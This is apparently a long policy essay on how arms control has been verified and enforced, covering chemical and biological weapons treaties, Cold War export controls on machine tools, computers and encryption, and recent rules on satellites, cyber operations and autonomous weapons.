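A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. The last row of the table covers plants that don't make any listed chemicals but might be able to. Phosphorus is a warning sign at these plants because nerve agents contain it, though many pesticides do too.

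The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. They give 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant and can stay for up to four days. For a Schedule 3 plant or one in the last group, they give five days' notice and normally stay for one day. The convention also caps each country's yearly inspections of these two groups at three plus 5 percent of the declared sites, with a maximum of 20. As a result, each site is less likely to be inspected in a country with a larger chemical industry. A country with 200 such sites would receive at most 13 inspections a year, an average chance of 6.5 percent per site. A country with 1,000 sites would receive at most 20, and the chance would fall to 2 percent.

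Chemical companies strongly influenced these rules. They did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. In 1989 they met government negotiators at a conference in Canberra. Several governments ran trial inspections at working plants to find out what an inspector would need to see. The companies mainly feared that inspectors would learn their recipes and production methods.

The negotiators responded by limiting what inspectors could see. A company can cover equipment unrelated to the inspection and negotiate access to sensitive areas. When inspectors analyse a sample, they can set their software to report only chemicals that match the agency's database, so they learn whether a banned chemical is present without seeing what else is in the company's product. The software setting serves the same purpose as the cover over a warhead, and it works because the inspectors' question is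 narrow enough for a machine to answer.

Routine visits go only to declared sites. The convention also lets any member state demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site anywhere in another member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. The host cannot legally refuse, although it can cover sensitive items and restrict access inside the site. Only a three-quarters vote of the organisation's executive council can stop a frivolous or abusive request.

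In the convention's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection. A government that asked for one and found nothing would be embarrassed, and its rival might demand one in return. The United States also weakened the principle of challenge inspections with its 1998 law implementing the convention, which lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

The convention's clearest achievement came from the older method of counting weapons. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents and destroyed them under inspection, with the United States finishing last in July 2023. The effect of industrial inspections is harder to judge, because nobody knows how many plants would have made weapons without them.

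Syria exposed the limits of both methods. It joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the organisation's investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The chlorine attack was plainly illegal under the general-purpose criterion, but the criterion could not have helped an inspector spot the attack in advance, because Syria could legally own chlorine.

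### Biology: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had already used a purpose test, banning germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It has no inspectorate and no declaration thresholds. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

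In 1972 this seemed a tolerable risk. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969, when its officials doubted they were much use in war, and the Soviet Union opposed intrusive inspections. But the Soviet government then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

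Nuclear material-balance accounting doesn't transfer to biology because germs multiply, so the amount that enters a laboratory doesn't limit the amount that can leave it. With enough food, a bacterium that divides every half-hour can increase about a million-fold in ten hours, so one milligram could become a kilogram. An inspector who knew exactly what a laboratory held on Monday would know very little about what it held on Tuesday.

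UN inspectors helped expose Iraq's biological weapons programme by tracing its purchases. Iraq said that its plant at Al Hakam made animal feed. In 1995 the inspectors asked foreign suppliers about their sales and learned that Iraq had bought nearly 40 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Iraq soon admitted that it had made biological weapons. The case was unusual because the Security Council had imposed the inspections after Iraq lost a war, as the Allies had done to Germany in 1919, and because the purchases were so large relative to Iraq's civilian demand. The same amount might pass unnoticed in a country with a big pharmaceutical industry.

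From 1995, members of the convention negotiated a protocol that would have added an inspection system. By the spring of 2001, the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. Countries would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and certain plants. A new organisation would have visited some of the declared sites at random and could have investigated suspected violations.

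In July 2001 the American delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected the text and said that redrafting could not fix it. He argued that the system would not catch cheats and would endanger national security and commercial secrets. Other governments would not go ahead without the United States, and the talks collapsed. When the convention's members met for a review that December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year.

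The claim about catching cheats had some merit. A fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, and a plant can clean it before visitors arrive. A US defence agency project called Bacchus had shown that a small germ factory could be built from ordinary commercial parts. Around 1999 and 2000, the agency's staff built one in Nevada for about $1.6 million and produced harmless relatives of anthrax, to learn whether intelligence agencies would notice it.

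The American drug industry objected to random visits. A chemical company could let an inspector test for a short list of banned substances and keep the rest of its work secret. In biotechnology, the valuable secret may be the organism itself or its growing conditions, and an inspector would need to know about both to judge whether the work was peaceful.

Biodefence made the problem harder because researchers who develop vaccines and detectors may need to grow the germs they are defending against. The New York Times revealed in September 2001 that the United States had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and planned to produce a vaccine-resistant strain of anthrax, in both cases to study defences. American officials considered this work legal, but they would have found it hard to prove this to a foreign inspector without showing where the defences were weak.

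Politics also mattered. George W. Bush's new administration was sceptical of several arms control treaties, and some developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen controls on exports of biological equipment. A friendlier administration might have accepted Tóth's text. Its visits would have made cheating riskier at large declared plants, but they would have done much less about a small, undeclared plant like the one in Nevada.

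The convention still has no verification system. A working group began a new attempt to strengthen it after the 2022 review conference, and verification is one of the group's seven topics. After its August 2026 session, the group had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a body to review new science but still disagreed sharply about transfers of materials and technology. The next review conference is due in 2027.

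### Satellites and the Space Shuttle

The United States and the Soviet Union also tried to limit anti-satellite weapons, which destroy or disable spacecraft. In 1967 they had banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspection of satellites. They could do without inspection partly because early spacecraft had few functions and the Americans could usually tell what each one did. US intelligence analysts judged in a 1966 report that it would be extremely difficult for the Soviet Union to hide a programme to put bombs in orbit.

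During the 1970s spacecraft became more versatile. A craft that can approach a satellite and dock with it for repairs can also damage it. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which was still under construction. It would have a robot arm and a large cargo bay, and would be able to manoeuvre next to a satellite. The Americans answered that the Shuttle was a civilian vehicle and that they would never use it as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check.

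The Soviet Union made new proposals in 1981 and 1982, which the Reagan administration turned down. In a 1984 report to Congress, the administration justified this by arguing that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because "ASAT [anti-satellite] capabilities are inherent in some systems developed for other missions". Close inspection of spacecraft might help, but it would also reveal information about some of America's most sensitive military equipment.

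A third round, from 1987 to 1989, failed in the same way. American officials said a ban would need on-site inspections, then decided they could not accept the risks. In the same years, the two governments let each other's inspectors into missile bases under the INF Treaty, so they could evidently agree on inspections when the inspectors were looking for a particular kind of missile.

It is debatable how far the difficulty of verification caused these failures. Relations between the two countries deteriorated after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and from 1983 Reagan wanted to develop space-based defences against missiles. His administration had reason to stress any difficulty that justified avoiding a ban, so its report to Congress is weaker evidence than the private British papers of the 1930s. The first round of talks is stronger evidence, because officials under Jimmy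 Carter wanted a verifiable agreement and admitted among themselves that verification would be extremely hard. Those talks had also stalled over the Shuttle before the invasion, even though the two governments signed a treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979.

Missiles had once posed a similar problem. In 1964, an American proposal to freeze missile numbers failed partly because both countries launched satellites and warheads on the same kinds of rocket from similar pads. By the early 1970s they kept most long-range missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. American intelligence could then tell them apart, so negotiators no longer needed inspectors to do it. Military and civilian versions of a technology can thus become less alike over time, as they did with rockets, or more alike, as they did with satellites.

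### Whether robots or software have a uranium

Inspectors of civilian industry were most effective when they could track a scarce material. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few plants can make and which have very few other uses. Chemical inspectors had no such material to track, but they could narrow a huge industry down to a few thousand plants by limiting inspections to certain chemicals and quantities. Governments have also tried to restrict supplies through export controls.

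Robots are made of common materials, and their motors, batteries and cameras are much the same as those in cars, power tools and phones. The best candidate for a scarce input may be the rare-earth magnets in the motors, because China makes most of the world's supply. But cars and wind turbines use far more of these magnets than robots do. Even if inspectors could account for 100,000 tonnes of magnets to within 1 percent, the 1,000 tonnes they were unsure about would be enough for a million robots, at a kilogram per robot.

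Legged robots currently come from a fairly narrow industry, and inspectors could visit the main manufacturers, but it is less clear what they would find. Enrichment, the hard part of making a uranium bomb, happens inside a plant that inspectors can watch. For an armed robot dog, the hard part is building the robot, which is legal, and the buyer can add the gun somewhere else.

Software is more like bacteria than uranium because it multiplies so easily. Most programs will run on an ordinary computer. The largest AI models are an exception, since developers train them on thousands of advanced chips from very few factories, and some researchers hope to treat those chips as the scarce material, like uranium. Chips are less suited to this role than uranium. Vaynman and Volpe find that semiconductors and high-performance computers are widely used in both military and civilian fields, and that the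 military and civilian types are hard to tell apart. They add that governments have had little reason to seek limits on such technologies, because competition in them has benefited both sides. The lack of a treaty on chips is therefore weak evidence that inspectors could never verify one.

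## 1949 to 2017: export control lists for machines, computers and code

A government can stop its own companies from selling to a rival without foreign permission, whereas inspectors need the consent of the country they inspect. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated such restrictions through shared lists of items that companies needed a licence to export. The lists worked best for large machines that few firms could build. Computers improved so quickly that the limits on them kept going out of date, and controls on code mostly caused problems for software companies and security researchers.

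### How an export control works

An export control starts with a list entry, which describes an item and often sets a control threshold, the technical value at which the item needs a licence. For example, members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of supplier countries founded in 1987, refuse nearly all exports of missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km (Héau, Maletta and Brockmann, *Export Control*, 2025). A quadcopter with a camera is far below that threshold. Control lists also cover some ordinary goods. Triethanolamine, which is used in soap and cosmetics, is listed because it is also an ingredient for making mustard gas.

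An exporter compares its product with the list and, if necessary, applies to its own government for a licence. Officials check who the buyer is and what the buyer wants the item for. They may ask the buyer to sign a promise about how the item will be used, and they sometimes visit the buyer after delivery. Exporters who lie risk fines, prison or a ban on exporting.

Since no list is complete, many countries add a catch-all control, which requires a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows or suspects that the buyer will use it for a forbidden purpose. According to Jones (2021), in *Trading Emerging Technologies*, these purposes are usually weapons of mass destruction and military use. An American rule of 2003 similarly depended on the buyer. It removed the licence requirement for most exports of ordinary microprocessors but kept it for military buyers in China and Russia.

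Unlike an arms control treaty, which limits its own parties, export controls limit other countries. They are much easier to start than a treaty because the suppliers keep their own weapons and secrets, and the target country doesn't have to agree. But the target country gets nothing in return, so it has good reason to cheat, buy elsewhere or build its own. Héau and colleagues point out that one country's controls have little effect unless it has a monopoly, which is why suppliers try to coordinate. Governments have since applied export controls to AI chips and, in China's case, to robots.

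### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

The first of these supplier groups was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to keep military and dual-use goods from the Soviet bloc and China. CoCom had no treaty, but *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that it could stop a member's export if other members objected.

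In the early 1980s the Soviet Union wanted quieter submarines. A propeller makes less noise if its blades are smooth and precisely shaped, and cutting such blades takes a machine that can move in several directions, or axes, at once. CoCom banned selling the Soviet bloc machine tools with three or more independent axes.

King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes how the Soviets evaded the ban. In 1981 a Soviet trade body with links to the KGB bought four nine-axis milling machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could shape propellers about nine metres across. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis model to a civilian plant in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state company, supplied the computers that guided the cutting and told its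 government that they were for the simpler machine. Both governments approved the exports. Toshiba Machine later sold the Soviets four five-axis machines disguised as drilling equipment.

The threshold was clear, since a nine-axis machine is easy to tell from a two-axis one. But the officials had approved a description on paper, and the licensing system had no reliable way to check it against the machine that was shipped. By one account, the sale came to light because an employee of a Japanese trading company that had helped arrange it wrote to CoCom. By another, American officials noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change back to the sale.

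Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost it an estimated $100 million or more. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. A Tokyo court convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives, but only for supplying parts and software after the machines were sold. The three-year time limit for prosecuting the sale itself had already passed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

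Estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. Toshiba said its workers had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union in 1983. American officials replied that the submarines became quiet only after the Japanese machines arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. The timing suggests that the Japanese machines may have helped, but there was another possible cause. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, sold secrets to Moscow from the late 1960s until 1985, and many analysts think the Soviet navy learned from them how easily the Americans could hear its submarines.

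### Suppliers' groups after the Cold War

CoCom closed in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries the controls should target. By then, suppliers worried more about the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons than about the Soviet bloc.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1974, after India's first nuclear test, with a list of items made specially for nuclear work. The group did little from 1978 to 1990. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had built much of its secret nuclear programme with general industrial equipment from abroad. In response, the group agreed in 1992 on controls for dual-use goods such as precise machine tools and very strong steels. It also tied export control to the safeguards system by making specialised nuclear items available only to countries that accepted international inspection of all their nuclear material.

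The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and covers conventional arms and related dual-use goods. Its 42 members, including Russia, change the control lists by consensus, so any one of them can block a new entry. Each government decides for itself which licences to grant. McLoughlin and Fergusson stress that, unlike under CoCom, no member can overrule another's decision. If one refuses a sale, another may legally make it. Members must report certain refusals to the group within 60 days, so the others at least learn that a suspicious buyer is looking for a supplier.

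These groups bound only their own members. In 2003, authorities seized centrifuge parts headed for Libya and exposed the network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan, who had also dealt with Iran and North Korea. The following year, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 required every UN member to have export controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, especially to terrorists. Héau and colleagues credit it with a large increase in the number of countries with working control systems. The resolution doesn't cover conventional weapons, such as a drone that drops grenades.

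### A performance limit for computers

American officials controlled computer exports by the machines' speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. From 1996 they sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Exports to allies in the first tier needed no licence, while countries in the fourth, such as Iran, could buy almost nothing. The hardest decisions concerned the third tier of about 50 countries, which included China, Russia, India and Israel.

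Suppose an American company wanted to sell a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a Russian university in late 1998. The limit for civilian buyers was 7,000, so the sale did not automatically need a licence. But a recent law made the company notify the government of any sale of a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to Russia and certain other countries. Four departments then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the company had to apply for a licence. If the buyer had been a Russian military laboratory, the company would have needed a licence from the start.

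The table shows how the limit for civilian buyers in these countries rose. The first two figures predate the tiers and applied more generally.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of the 1992 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 1 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 8 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 36 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 63 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 103 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 144 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 436 |
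| January 2002 | 190,000 | 974 |

The limit doubled almost ten times in ten years. The increases were needed to keep ordinary computers free of licence requirements. By 2004 a typical new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so the 1996 limit would have covered many home computers.

*Export Controls* (1999), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, shows how closely officials followed the market when setting limits. Motorola and AMD were already selling single chips that exceeded the existing 2,000-MTOPS limit for military buyers. Intel expected that by July 2000 its chips would deliver 6,250 MTOPS in a four-processor computer and 12,251 in an eight-processor one. The new limits were just above these figures, at 6,500 for military buyers and 12,300 for civilian buyers.

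The White House raised the limits because it thought the computers below the new ones were too widely available to control. In its report to Congress, it said that armed forces used computers of every speed and that no limit could separate the militarily useful ones from the rest. The threshold therefore depended on which computers governments could still withhold, and had little to do with how dangerous any particular machine was.

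Industry also pressed for the changes, sometimes on weak evidence. The government justified the 2002 increase by saying that ten companies would soon sell computers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which together could reach about 190,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten was making such a machine. The Commerce Department had not done a formal study of foreign supply, because manufacturers had made their case informally.

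Checking on buyers was difficult too. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licences, and after two years of negotiation Russia moved them to a new commercial centre in the same town. A Sun computer reached a Chinese military research institute through a Hong Kong distributor, and China later returned it. The United States could refuse a sale on its own, but it needed China's consent to inspect delivered computers there, and China allowed no such visits until 1998. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were overdue, although some were for machines that were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

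### Clusters and a new formula

Buyers could also connect many slower computers into a cluster that shared the work. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from easily available parts, when the limit was 28,000. An eight-processor Intel computer of 1999 was rated at 8,983 MTOPS, well under the limit, but eight of them had a combined theoretical rating of about 72,000. Real clusters lose some of this speed because the machines have to wait for data from one another.

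In 2006 the United States adopted a new Wassenaar formula, adjusted peak performance, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains. The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that handles export licences. The formula takes a computer's peak speed in teraflops, or trillions of high-precision calculations per second, and multiplies it by a weight. Vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, have a weight of 0.9, and other processors have a weight of 0.3. The limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops:

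- A vector machine needed a licence above 0.75 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.83 teraflops.
- An ordinary cluster needed one above 0.75 ÷ 0.3, or 2.5 teraflops.

Ordinary machines could therefore be three times as fast before they needed a licence. Officials wanted to keep controlling the specialised supercomputers their own weapons laboratories valued, but stop controlling machines that others could assemble from common parts. They set the threshold at 0.75 partly because China already had clusters on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The new formula suited the technology better than the old one, but it didn't stop anyone from building a cluster.

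### Encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, American law treated most strong encryption as a munition, although banks and shops needed it as much as armies did. Only weak versions were fairly easy to export, so Netscape sold Americans a web browser with 128-bit keys and gave most foreign users one with 40-bit keys.

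Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, tried them on about 120 computers and broke a message from the export browser in eight days. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many values, but in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke one in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

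The rules also treated printed code differently from code on disk. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Philip Karn that he could freely export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but needed a licence to export a floppy disk with the same programs. A few years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed source code of PGP, an American program for encrypting email, and turned it back into working software.

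Control over encryption exports passed from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the encryption code in one case was protected speech, but it later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case. In January 2000 the government lifted most restrictions. Companies could export encryption of any strength to most private customers after a review, and anyone could post source code online if they notified the government.

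Because of the controls, millions of people outside the United States used weaker encryption for several years. Determined opponents could find strong encryption elsewhere, so the controls probably harmed the security of ordinary customers most. Some of the weakness outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

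### Intrusion software

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, activists discovered that repressive governments had used Western software to spy on dissidents. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar members to control exports of "intrusion software" and systems for monitoring internet traffic. The controls define intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts data or makes a program follow instructions from outside (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*).

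The entry controlled the products that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, such as the kits that surveillance companies sell to police forces. It did not control intrusion software itself. If it had, someone with an infected laptop might have needed a licence to take it abroad. The entry also controlled the "technology" for developing intrusion software, and most of the problems began with that control.

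*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), published in the US government's official journal, the Federal Register, set out the American plan for carrying out the agreement. The plan required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It covered commercial tools for penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to attack its own network, and unpublished research on security flaws. Officials would normally refuse licences for products that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker.

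Security researchers objected that defenders need the same knowledge as attackers. Researchers often show that a flaw is real by writing a short program that exploits it. Cheri McGuire of the security company Symantec said, "Security does not differentiate intent of use." The trade publication SC Media gave the example of an American who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product and needs a licence before warning the company. Even a conversation with a foreign colleague in the same office could count as an export. Security companies added that some protective programs change how other software runs, much as the definition described.

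Nearly 300 comments arrived, and the Commerce Department withdrew the plan. The United States asked the other Wassenaar members to narrow the entry in 2016 and failed, because a change needed everyone's agreement. It succeeded in December 2017. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lists three main changes:

- The entry now covers software for the "command and control" of intrusion software, a narrower group than anything that communicates with it.
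- The controls on technology exempt the sharing of information to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack.
- Products that only deliver basic software updates are exempt.

The second change resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's test of purpose. The same exploit can be exempt when a researcher sends it to the software's maker but require a licence when a surveillance company sends it to a customer. This protects researchers better than a purely technical definition, but officials have to rely more on what the sender tells them.

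The entry's effect on surveillance companies is less clear. The European Union added it to its list in 2015, yet Hinck notes that reports of European companies selling spying tools to Middle Eastern rulers continued. Because each Wassenaar member grants its own licences, a company can still sell a listed product to such a buyer if its government approves.

### The exemption for published code

American export controls do not apply to software or technical information that its owner has published, and the Wassenaar lists have a similar exemption for material in the "public domain". Here that means material anyone can obtain and pass on, even if the author keeps the copyright. Encryption code has had some extra conditions, such as a requirement to notify the government.

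The exemption covers most open-source software, whose developers post the code for anyone to read and reuse. A company may need a licence to send a listed program privately to one foreign customer, but it can publish the same program without one, and then any army can download it. This seems counterproductive if the aim is to keep the program from a particular army. Defenders usually argue that governments can't recall what is already public, and that licensing publication would restrict science and free speech.

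The exemption didn't protect the conversations for which the researchers of 2015 needed it most, because these took place before publication. Researchers normally keep a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it. Unpublished improvements to open-source code, and private advice on adapting it, also remain controlled if they fall under a list entry. If a drone company publishes its basic navigation program but sells a secret military version, a government can still control the military version.

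### Do buyers slow down or find substitutes?

After the Soviet bloc collapsed, Western observers saw how far its technology lagged behind. McLoughlin and Fergusson treat this lag as a sign of CoCom's impact, but central planning explains it at least as well. The propeller machines are more specific evidence of CoCom's impact. After three decades of controls, the Soviet Union still arranged an elaborate fraud to get eight foreign machines, so its own industry probably couldn't make equally good ones soon enough.

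The evidence on computers is more mixed. India built up its own supercomputer programme after the United States refused to sell it a leading Cray machine in the 1980s. By 2000 an Indian facility on an American blacklist was advertising its own cluster designs. But officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one, because operators without a manufacturer's software had to do much of the work by hand. A Defense Department analysis in 2001 found that clusters did not match a single powerful machine. GAO also said the 2002 increase would let countries buy computers they had struggled to build. None of this evidence compares a restricted buyer with a similar unrestricted one, so it can't show how long the controls delayed buyers.

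Supporters of export controls can answer that delay is the aim. If computing power doubles every year, a country that is two years behind has a quarter of the power. That could matter in a continuing contest, such as finding submarines or breaking codes, but a country loses little by being behind if it already has enough computing power for a fixed task, such as designing a basic nuclear bomb. The designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. For more advanced warheads, a 1998 Energy Department study found that the value of faster computers also depended on good data from past nuclear tests, which export controls on computers do not affect.

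Jones finds that attempts to control new technologies before their military use is clear have largely failed. The suppliers' groups considered controls on 3D printers for missile work in 2014 and for nuclear work in 2016 but did not agree on them. Wassenaar members did agree to control a specialised kind of printer that makes turbine blades for jet engines. This kept buyers from using a printer to get round existing controls on other equipment for making such blades.

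## 2013 to 2026: rules on use for autonomous weapons, cyber operations and satellites

The export entry on intrusion software caused trouble because its wording also covered tools used to defend computers. A rule on use avoids this problem by restricting what governments do. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, from the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, recommends such rules for AI, cyber operations and space. It notes that it is hard to define what counts as a "weapon" among these technologies, and that many of them only make other weapons work better.

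Other governments usually learn of a violation from its effects, which reveal more for some technologies than for others. When a missile hits a satellite, anyone with a good enough radar can see the debris. The victim of a cyberattack can see the damage but may struggle to prove who caused it. After a drone strike, outsiders may know which army sent the drone but cannot tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

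### Satellites: a rule anyone can check by the debris

On 15 November 2021 Russia fired a missile at one of its own dead satellites, Cosmos 1408, and broke it into more than 1,500 pieces large enough to track. The crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter in their docked capsules. In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth to a satellite without going into orbit.

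The pledge avoids the question of how to tell a weapon from a spacecraft that can dock with others, which had stalled the Cold War talks on anti-satellite weapons. A government that makes the promise can keep its missiles and its secrets, as long as it doesn't destroy a satellite in a test. Military radars and several private companies can track the debris from such a test in low orbit, down to pieces about 10 centimetres across. All the pieces start from the same point, so analysts can trace their orbits back to find out when and where the satellite broke up. To rule out an accident, such as a battery explosion, they can check whether early-warning satellites detected the heat of a missile launch a few minutes earlier.

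At least 37 countries had made the same promise by the end of 2023, and in December 2022 the UN General Assembly supported it by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. These three and the United States are the only countries that have destroyed satellites with direct-ascent missiles. Russia and China objected that the pledge let the United States keep and improve its weapons. The United States also had less need of another test, since it had destroyed a satellite with a ship-launched missile in 2008. The pledge doesn't cover jamming, lasers, tests that deliberately miss, or attacks in wartime.

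No country carried out a destructive test in the three years after the pledge, but this is weak evidence that the pledge worked, because countries had carried out only four in the previous 15 years. If tests happened at random at that rate, a three-year gap would occur about 45 percent of the time even without the pledge.

### Cyber operations: visible damage and deniable attackers

In *Präventive Rüstungskontrolle*, Dickow, Hansel and Mutschler (2015) explain that a ban on cyber weapons would be hard to write because breaking into a network depends on knowing about flaws in its software and careless habits among its users. A government can hardly ban that knowledge. If most states gave it up, their defences would get worse, and a state that cheated would gain even more. Dickow and colleagues therefore favour norms of behaviour.

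In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 voluntary norms at the United Nations. The most important is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support a cyber operation that breaches its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. States should also not attack the emergency teams that repair networks after an attack, or knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful attacks. They should help each other, for example when a country's infrastructure is under attack. The norms do not forbid states from owning hacking tools, but states should try to stop malicious ones from spreading.

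On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on its members to follow the norms. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack almost five years later, and Russia denied involvement.

Later UN groups mostly explained the norms and widened support for them. A group of experts failed to agree in 2017, partly because its members disputed how the law of self-defence applies to cyberattacks. In 2021 a working group open to every UN member endorsed the norms by consensus. That year a separate group of 25 experts added guidance on each norm and named health care as an example of critical infrastructure. A second open working group set up a directory of officials whom other governments can contact during an incident, and in July 2025 it agreed to create a permanent forum.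 Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes shared concern about ransomware and commercial intrusion tools, and disagreement over whether the talks should extend to cybercrime and disinformation. None of these groups created a body to decide who was behind an attack.

Examples of breaches from these years are easy to find. In June 2017 attackers hid destructive software, later called NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread to companies around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military eight months later. In February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on the satellite network of Viasat, an American company. The attack also cut off remote monitoring of about 5,800 wind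 turbines in Germany. Western governments blamed Russia in May.

Preparations for an attack are harder to judge. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies said that Chinese state hackers had entered the networks of American energy, water and transport companies, in some cases at least five years earlier, to be able to disrupt these services in a crisis. China denied it. Even if the accusation is true, the hackers may not have broken the 2015 norm on infrastructure, because they had not yet damaged anything. Dickow and colleagues note that soldiers, spies and criminals break in using almost identical methods, so the victim can't be sure what an intruder is planning.

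The best evidence of compliance comes from a narrower agreement between China and the United States, made in September 2015, not to steal each other's trade secrets through hacking for commercial gain. By mid-2016 the security company FireEye was seeing far fewer break-ins by Chinese groups. However, it dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, soon after the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking and more than a year before the agreement. In 2018 American officials accused China of breaking its promise. The agreement may have helped for a while, but the threat of prosecution and sanctions probably mattered at least as much.

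### Autonomous weapons: what to ban and what to regulate

In November 2013, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, and they have done so in Geneva since 2014. The convention is a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties add a separate protocol for each type of weapon, and each protocol binds only the countries that join it. The 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war, which is rare for a weapons ban. The parties have not agreed on a new protocol since 2003.

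In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to write the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years, and its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising the single draft it worked from. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator".

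A drone that an officer sends over a valley to attack any tank it recognises would count as autonomous under this draft, even though the officer chose the type of target. The final version, which the group adopted on 4 September 2026, excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes this exclusion. An officer who picks out one tank on a screen and orders the strike is therefore not using an autonomous weapon, even if software steers the drone for the last kilometre.

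The two-tier December draft would have banned the use of autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, cannot be aimed at a specific military target, or cannot otherwise comply with the laws of war. It would also have banned the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects its users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. The draft would have limited ownership to some extent too, because states would have had to refrain from making, storing or transferring weapons that could not comply, except for a few to train with or to develop defences against.

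States could use other autonomous weapons under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In practice, commanders would limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that the weapon could make by itself, and they would need a way to deactivate it in time. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission parameters, for example through what it learned in flight, without a person's involvement.

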